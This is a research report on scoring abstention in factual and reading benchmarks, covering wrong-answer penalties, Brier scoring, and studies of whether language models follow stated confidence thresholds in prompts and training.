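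Counting only the attempted questions would go much further in the same direction, since a model that answered one question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a collection of factuality tests, reports this "attempted accuracy" but notes that it encourages models to hedge. Its main measure for short factual questions is still plain accuracy.

CRAG has a different weakness, which matters more for reading tests. In its first task, a system gets up to five web pages per question, and Yang and colleagues estimate that the top five pages contain the answer for about 69% of the questions. For the other 31%, "I can't find the answer" is a correct report about the pages, but it earns zero. That is more than a wrong answer earns, but the same as this response earns when the answer is on the first page.

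### Current results on AA-Omniscience

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered 39% correctly but scored lower because they gave more wrong answers.

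Scores have since risen so much that a model that refuses every question can no longer compete with the best. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra reached 44, according to the *AA-Omniscience* page of Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy. Its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

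The page also ranks models by accuracy and by "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that are not fully right. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon is next with 11%.

The company's overall Intelligence Index uses these two measures rather than the net score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model's total can fall when it answers one more question correctly. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions gets 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 in total. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its total falls to 8.35, because the 22 wrong answers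 are now a larger share of its wrong answers and abstentions combined. Another right answer always raises the net score.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A penalty reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. An alternative is to ask for an answer together with a probability that it is right, and to score the probability. The best-known way of doing this is the Brier score. If the model states a confidence q, its Brier score for that answer is

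(q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best average result by stating the probability it actually believes. If that probability is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. For an answer that is 45% likely to be right, stating 45% gives an average of about 0.25, while stating 90% gives 0.45. Exaggeration therefore costs points, and so does false modesty.

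Used alone, the Brier score doesn't reward knowledge, since a wrong answer given with zero confidence scores perfectly. The score also combines calibration (whether stated probabilities match actual success rates) with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a better score doesn't show which of the two improved (Terven et al.).

Adding accuracy solves the first problem and also connects the Brier score to error penalties. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold, and we average the marks that Terven and colleagues use over every threshold from 0 to 1. A right answer with confidence q then earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. Both equal half of

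y − (q − y)².

Averaged over a whole test, this is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. It amounts to testing the model at every penalty with one set of replies, so there is no need to choose L, although weighting all thresholds equally is also a choice.

This works only if the probability estimates are good enough. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their answers on SimpleQA, and all of them consistently overstated it. Terven and colleagues obtained better estimates by training a separate component to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The system showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a filter based on the original model's own estimates had a coverage of 20.2% and an error rate of 23.0% among the answers shown. The trained component raised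 coverage to 30.9% and lowered the error rate to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another factual question set, it still did better than the filter but worse than a system that always abstained. The estimates had been adjusted to TriviaQA and evidently did not work as well on NQ-Open.

### When "unknown" can be the right answer

The rules above assume that every question has an answer. In a reading test with unanswerable questions, the NA answer is sometimes correct and should earn a point. It is harder to decide how to score an NA answer to a question that the text does answer.

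| | Right answer | Wrong answer | NA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text gives the answer | 1 | −L | 0 or −L? |
| Text is silent | Impossible | −L | 1 |

Scoring a wrong NA as 0 or as a loss of L points is defensible, because a bare "Unknown" can express doubt, which should score 0, or a false claim that the text doesn't give the answer, which should lose L points. A tenant told that a lease doesn't mention pets, when clause 12 bans them, may be no better off than one told that it allows them.

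Suppose first that a wrong NA gets 0. The derivation that follows is this report's own and does not come from a published source. Let p be the probability that the model's best substantive answer is right, and s the probability that the text is silent. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. The NA answer earns 1 point if the text is silent and nothing otherwise, so it earns s. Answering is better if

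p − (1 − p)L > s,

which rearranges to

p > (L + s) / (1 + L).

If s is zero, this is the ordinary threshold. The threshold rises with the chance that the text doesn't give the answer, because answering forfeits a possible point for NA.

Take the question about Ada's brother again, with a 45% chance that the answer is Paris, a 20% chance that it is Lyon and a 35% chance that the text doesn't give the answer. Without a penalty, the best reply is "Paris". With L = 1, "Paris" earns 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 on average and NA earns 0.35, so the model should reply NA. The threshold has risen to 67.5%. The best reply changes from "Paris" to NA at a penalty of about 0.18.

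The rule has a consequence that is easy to miss. The probabilities p and s can't add up to more than 100%, so a high s leaves too little room for p to reach the threshold. Answering can be the best reply only if

s < 1 / (2 + L).

With L = 1, a model should always reply NA if the probability that the text doesn't give the answer is more than one in three, however good its leading candidate is. Even if it could rule out Lyon, "Paris" would have a probability of only 65%. The threshold falls to 20% with L = 3 and to about 9% with L = 9. A penalty that seems moderate on a test like SimpleQA can therefore require a lot of caution in a reading test.

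Now suppose that a wrong NA loses L points, like any other wrong answer. NA then earns s − (1 − s)L, and answering is better whenever p > s. This condition doesn't depend on L, so the best reply is the most likely label, as under plain accuracy, and the penalty no longer creates the incentive it was meant to create.

A separate "not sure" reply worth 0 points would restore it. The model would then choose between its best answer and a reply that the text doesn't give the answer, and would give the more likely of the two if its probability exceeded the ordinary threshold t. Otherwise it would reply "not sure". With L = 1, that is the best reply about Ada's brother, because the threshold is 50% and the two probabilities are 45% and 35%. It also seems to be the most accurate description of the model's uncertainty.

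Without that option, giving 0 for a wrong NA can reward a false statement. The reader in chapter ten who remembers that the culprit was either the cook or the passenger knows that the text has named one of them, so s is zero. With L = 3, guessing between the two loses 1 point on average, while "The text does not say" loses nothing, so the reader scores better by giving an answer they know is false.

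### Models A and B with a penalty

The two models' results on the invented 100-question test show how much the mark for an unnecessary NA matters. Model A gave 72 correct replies and 28 wrong answers. Model B gave 68 correct replies, 6 wrong answers and 26 unnecessary NAs.

| Marking | Model A | Model B | Always NA | Perfect, but never gives NA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, wrong NA gets 0 | 44 | 62 | 20 | 60 |
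| L = 1, wrong NA gets −1 | 44 | 36 | −60 | 60 |
| L = 3, wrong NA gets 0 | −12 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| L = 9, wrong NA gets 0 | −180 | 14 | 20 | −100 |

With L = 1 and no penalty for a wrong NA, A scores 72 − 28 = 44 and B scores 68 − 6 = 62. B overtakes both A and a reader that gets every answerable question right but invents answers to the rest. If a wrong NA also loses a point, B drops to 36 and A is ahead again. With L = 9, B falls behind a program that replies "Unknown" without reading anything. On a reading test, that program scores 20, not zero, so a positive score doesn't show that a model has done better than always answering NA.

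The same marking would change which strategy scores higher in OAKS. In the sample timeline for *Pride and Prejudice*, always choosing "He is proud and disagreeable" beats always choosing NA under plain accuracy. With L = 1, the first strategy scores 7 − 12 = −5 and the second scores 3. A penalty would also distinguish a model that keeps choosing NA for too long from one that names the wrong opinion. It wouldn't separate early guesses from outdated answers, because both are substantive wrong answers and lose the same number of points.

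Multiple-choice tests like OAKS-Novel could avoid the question of how to mark a wrong NA by having the model give a probability for every option, including NA. The Brier score would then add up the squared errors. For Ada's brother, the model would give 45% for Paris, 20% for Lyon and 35% for NA. These figures show both the model's confidence that the text gives the answer and its confidence in each possible answer. OAKS would need a different prompt, since its models reply with a single letter.

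### Objections to a penalty

The size of the penalty is largely arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues concede, and it can decide which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score on AA-Omniscience imply that it got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini leads by eight points at L = 1. With the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggest a future version could use, the two models would be almost level, at about 56 for Gemini and 57 for Claude. At L = 3, Gemini would lead by more than 40 points.

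Open rubrics reduce this problem but don't remove it. Stating the penalty is at least fair to the model, and reporting results at several penalties shows where the order changes, but producing a single ranking still requires choosing one penalty or averaging across several. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and reporting calibration alongside accuracy. Anyone could then apply the penalty that fits their use. Ravikumar would also exclude safety refusals from the abstention count, because they come from a policy rather than from doubt.

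A penalty can also reward caution too much. Claude 3 Haiku's win over GPT-4o is an example, since few users would prefer a model that answers far fewer questions correctly. Measures that count only errors are worse. On the original AA-Omniscience, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It has about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it presumably achieved that rate by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, which must have been most of the test.

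Jackson and colleagues reply that extreme caution was rare in practice. The most cautious of their 36 models still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. This is reassuring about models whose developers had not yet seen the index, but less so about models tuned to do well on it. But a model can give fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's accuracy was four points higher.

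Finally, if the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the score depends partly on luck. The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so a model can't work out from it how high its confidence should be before it answers. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and are equally well calibrated, but one answers when its confidence is above 50% and the other when it is above 75%. On ten questions where both have 60% confidence, the first scores 2 points on average with L = 1, and the second scores 0. With L = 3, the first would lose 6 points on average, and the second would still score 0.

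This is arguably a realistic test, because users rarely say how bad a mistake would be for them and a model needs a sensible default. If so, the penalty should be based on evidence about what users want. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1 to match the reward for a right answer, which makes the score easy to interpret but doesn't show that 50% is the right default for questions about law or medicine.

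## Whether models follow the marking scheme

A penalty for wrong answers encourages abstention only if the model responds to it. Researchers have tried stating the penalty in the prompt and building it into the training reward. Both can change how often models abstain, but there is much weaker evidence that models abstain on the right questions and at the level of confidence the penalty implies.

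### Four leading models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first asked the questions without a scoring rule and then added one of four rules. One rule told the model never to abstain. The other three told it to abstain if its answer was less than 50%, 75% or 90% likely to be right, and offered that percentage as credit for abstaining. The four rules correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

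The researchers combined these prompts with their consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. A model that makes up a birthday will often make up a different one the second time, so the check catches many made-up answers, but it misses errors that the model repeats.

The published scores imply these results without a stated rule, in percent:

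| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. It also removed some right answers, because a model can be right the first time and wrong the second. Plain accuracy gives no credit for removing wrong answers, so the check lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points.

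With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every score, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 and from 0.14 to 0.17 for Claude. With no penalty, the altered check, which picks the better of two answers, raised scores by only one or two points.

Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the check. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule in the prompt raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude, which had left a third of the questions unanswered, gained nine points of accuracy when told never to abstain. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in every case but one.

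The models still abstained too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. To score above zero, a model must get more than 75% of its attempted answers right at a penalty of 3, and more than 90% at a penalty of 9. Without a stated rule, Gemini was right on about 72% of its attempts and the others on 51 to 55%, so they had to become much more selective.

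A model that judged its chances accurately and applied the rule should not score below zero on average at any penalty, because it would answer only when the odds favoured it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. But a model could also score below zero if it estimated its chances well but failed to compare them with the threshold, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

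### Naming the reply and raising the threshold

Moon designed a study to separate them. It tested four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each saved at three stages of the training that follows pretraining, for a total of 12 checkpoints. It used 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The prompts used the *Nature* experiment's wording of the rule.

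For 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the models' abstention rates (in percent) with and without this line. The last three rows are for larger models that Moon tested in addition to the 12.

| Model | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | No rule, with line | 50%, with line | 90%, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
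| Average of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a stricter threshold should raise abstention.

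Abstention at 93% has almost no room to rise, but the stricter threshold didn't raise abstention without the line either. In four other models that abstained on 38 to 66% of questions with the line, the stricter threshold added at most 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

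The individual decisions were often inconsistent too. A model that declines a question when the threshold is 50% should also decline it when the threshold is 90%. Moon compared decisions across five thresholds and found reversals of this kind on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst checkpoint. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might itself change the model's confidence in its answer.

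### Three conditions for following a threshold

According to Moon, a model can follow a stated threshold profitably only under three conditions:

1. Abstaining is an available reply.
2. The model compares the threshold with a probability of being right.
3. The model has a usable estimate of that probability and bases its decision on it.

The "I abstain" line only makes abstaining an available reply. If a benchmark reports only an abstention rate, readers therefore can't tell whether a model followed the marking scheme or merely reacted to the mention of abstaining.

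To test whether models compare the probability with the threshold, Moon showed each model its own answer to a question, told it that the answer was, say, 70% likely to be correct, gave the rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should submit if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a measure where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

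Overconfidence can't fully explain that result, since the models no longer had to estimate anything. The evidence is clearest for OLMo 3, which relied mostly on the supplied number. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own judgement of the answer, so the test doesn't isolate their ability to compare the two numbers. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31, yet they hardly abstained more on ordinary questions when the threshold rose. Evidently, a model that can compare two stated numbers won't necessarily compare its own confidence with a threshold.

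Evidence on the models' own estimates of whether their answers are correct is less stable. On average, the checkpoints declined more correct answers than they would have at the same coverage if they had declined the answers with the lowest estimates. The size of this difference varied with the checkpoint and with how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts, and some related results changed with the grader.

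Abstaining on nearly everything can also be reasonable for a weak model. With the line and a 50% threshold, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and when forced to answer those, it got only 32% right. If its confidence was below 50% on each one, declining was consistent with the rule, though it would still have failed to identify the questions it could answer.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

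A developer can have a program apply the rule instead of relying on the model to do it. In Moon's version, the model first answers every question. Moon then asks it in a new chat whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability it gives to "true" as a confidence score. Because such scores are often too high or too low, Moon adjusts them using questions with known answers. The program then releases an answer only if the adjusted score exceeds the threshold.

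The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last two columns give the score minus what always abstaining would earn, when each abstention earns credit equal to the threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage, line | Coverage, external | Accuracy of answers, line | Accuracy of answers, external | Score, line | Score, external |
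|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

Coverage now falls as the threshold rises, which is guaranteed when a program makes the decision. The score clearly improves only at 50%, where the external threshold let through far more answers and most of them were right. At 75% the difference is too small to be sure of, and at 90% neither method scores noticeably better than declining every question.

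These results also depend on adjusting the scores with suitable questions. When Moon adjusted the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the program released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When the adjustment was made on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program released fewer answers than it could have but still scored higher than always abstaining at a threshold of 50%. A developer using an external threshold on legal documents would therefore need labelled questions about legal documents.

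### Where larger models agree and differ

Larger models can also fail to adjust to the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiskEval, which states a penalty in the prompt and varies it from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the models answered nearly every question at every penalty. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

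The table gives results for five of the ten models on that test, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
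| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

Applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence improved every score, so their confidence contained information that their decisions did not use. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" they might be wrong but fail to act on it. That seems too generous for this test, because GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 84 percentage points on average, and all ten models scored below zero even with the correct threshold applied.

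Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, made prompting more effective by combining a request for a stated confidence, marks that reward abstaining and a short list of principles about honesty. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right, p, is above 70%, because p − (1 − p) must exceed 0.4.

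After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether it would have answered incorrectly. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Wrong guesses withheld | Right guesses withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say I don't know if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |
| Threshold on stated confidence, same coverage | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |

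The plain instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its correct answers and made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of the questions. I-CALM was more selective. On average across three models, it did better than ranking answers by stated confidence and releasing the same number, but it did slightly worse for GPT-5 mini.

However, I-CALM didn't bring GPT-5 mini up to the announced threshold. When the model answered, it was right about 64% of the time, below the required 70%. Under the announced marks, it earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by abstaining every time.

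Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of the three components. In the *Nature* wording that Moon used, the threshold is a reward for abstaining, yet raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the results are compatible if models respond to whether abstaining is rewarded at all, and much less to the size of the reward.

According to Moon's summary, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose but still departed widely from it. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, when it should have declined only those on which it had almost no idea. Kumaran and colleagues also found causal evidence in one model that internal confidence drives abstention.

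None of these studies found models that follow a stated threshold closely. Their results differ on whether models respond to it at all, and model size explains only part of the difference. The leading models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, while the final versions of Moon's four small models showed no detectable increase on a similar set of questions. But the models that RiskEval found unresponsive include DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger than any model Moon tested.

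Question difficulty may also matter, since Humanity's Last Exam is much harder than SimpleQA. The wording may matter too, because the *Nature* prompts stated the required probability directly, while RiskEval varied a penalty. But Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they tried penalty wording on a small scale. The models named in these studies all date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

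### Training with a penalty

If models respond poorly to a rule in the prompt, developers can try rewarding the right behaviour in training. In an early experiment, Terven and colleagues tested fairly directly whether accuracy marking teaches models to guess. They trained versions of three open models with two different rewards. One was plain accuracy, and the other penalised wrong answers according to a threshold stated in the prompt.

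They then tested the models at thresholds of 60% and 80% on 2,000 new questions from each of two sets. The table gives average scores with the penalty applied. A model that always abstains scores zero.

| Model | Questions | Trained for accuracy | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | −0.133 | +0.034 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-Open | −0.347 | −0.037 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | −0.136 | −0.004 |
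| Qwen3-1.7B | NQ-Open | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | TriviaQA | −0.371 | −0.034 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | NQ-Open | −0.498 | −0.043 |

Training with the penalty helped in all six comparisons, which supports the argument that rewarding accuracy alone encourages guessing. It is weaker evidence that the models learned when to guess, because five of the six scores after penalty training are still slightly below zero, and a model could get most of the improvement by abstaining more often on all questions.

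In the main study, published in October 2026, Terven and colleagues examined this more closely, using 12 training runs on Qwen3-14B to compare four variants of reinforcement learning. In this method, the model generates replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested at 65% and 85%. The table shows two of the variants on TriviaQA, along with the separately trained answer selector.

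| Method | Score | Coverage | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Trained, penalty matches the stated threshold | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Trained, penalty always set for 75% | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Separate answer selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Training made the model far more cautious, and the answers it still gave were more accurate. But matching the penalty to the stated threshold had no reliable advantage over a fixed penalty, doing better in two of three repetitions and worse in the third. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the matched version's coverage by only 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the fixed-penalty version. With the answer selector, where a program applies the threshold, the same change lowered coverage from about 41% to 21%.

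Part of the difficulty comes from how this kind of training uses the reward. The model produces several replies to a question, and training compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. Suppose all the replies are answers and one is right. At a threshold of 60%, the right answer earns 0.40 and the wrong ones −0.60. At 90%, they earn 0.10 and −0.90. The gap is 1 point in both cases, so the threshold doesn't affect the comparison. It affects training only if the replies include at least one abstention, which earns 0.60 or 0.90 more than a wrong answer. Terven and colleagues describe this as one difficulty but don't claim that it explains their mixed results.

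Moon avoided the comparison of rewards by training OLMo 3 7B on examples of what to do at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at a more lenient threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. After training at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, though this was a single run with more training examples. Asking for a short reply raised the share answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90% in the first version, and to 93% in the second.

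Reports that Moon summarises fit this pattern. Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025) put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning, but the model's decisions stayed insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that one model trained to adapt to different penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for a single penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. It may therefore be easier to train a model to have a fixed degree of caution than to train it to adjust its caution to the penalty.

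TruthRL, another method, uses a fixed scheme of this kind, with different rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Terven and colleagues point out that TruthRL's data, verification and training settings differ from those of their own method, so its success doesn't show that any one change would fix theirs.

Training can also make a model abstain too much. According to Moon's summary, Che and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can collapse into always abstaining. This could happen because, at a penalty of 9, a model that is right 60% of the time loses an average of 3 points per answer, so it would score better by declining every question. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", they all earn zero, and with no difference in reward, training doesn't push the model back towards answering. Moon's first trained version of OLMo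 3, which learned from examples rather than by reinforcement learning, also declined all 300 questions in a version of SimpleQA at thresholds of 75% and 90%.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Training can instead reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right, and leave the decision about whether to show the answer for later. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, which amounts to testing the model at every penalty for wrong answers at once.

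When the reward includes accuracy, a model gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If it states its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, a model can gain by being deliberately wrong, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence would earn 0.

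Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones in a third of the examples, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training aimed at accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the last two columns show averages over six other question sets.

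| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained for accuracy | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than a point of accuracy. On other question sets, training for accuracy made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the original error. The remaining error averaged 21 points, which is still large. A program that applied a 75% threshold to confidence estimates with that much error would release many answers it should withhold.

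Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the accuracy-trained model the same instructions for this analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

### From memory to a supplied text

Apart from the HotpotQA work, these studies mostly use questions that a model has to answer from memory or by reasoning. Applying their findings to reading benchmarks therefore requires inference, and some findings are more likely to carry over than others.

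Models probably respond weakly to a threshold on reading questions too. They did so even when Moon gave them the probability of being right, and a model that doesn't compare a given probability with a threshold is unlikely to start just because its answer comes from a passage. The effect of naming the reply probably carries over as well. On long passages, Eltahir and colleagues found that models invented answers less often but abstained unnecessarily more often when the options included "none of these", although the formats also differed in other ways.

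The amount of overconfidence is harder to predict. A model given a lease can search it again before answering, while a model that only partly recalls a birthday has nothing to check it against. Rereading the text could make the model's estimates much better, but it could also make them worse if the text contains a plausible wrong answer, as SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs do.

The HotpotQA results are only indirect evidence of whether models follow a marking scheme. They show that a model can learn to state a reasonable confidence after training on texts with missing evidence. But Damani and colleagues rewarded stated confidence, not a choice between answering and abstaining, and their main figures don't separate questions by how many relevant paragraphs were missing. A model could state 30% confidence because the text lacks a fact or because it had trouble combining two facts that are both there.

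OAKS would allow a more direct test. Its prompt could state a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer in one run and 9 in another, with no penalty for an unnecessary NA. Under the higher penalty, a model that followed the rule would keep replying NA for at least as long as under the lower one, and would name the culprit only when the text made the answer nearly certain. Comparing the replies with the existing gold answers would show whether the extra caution prevented early guesses or only delayed correct answers.
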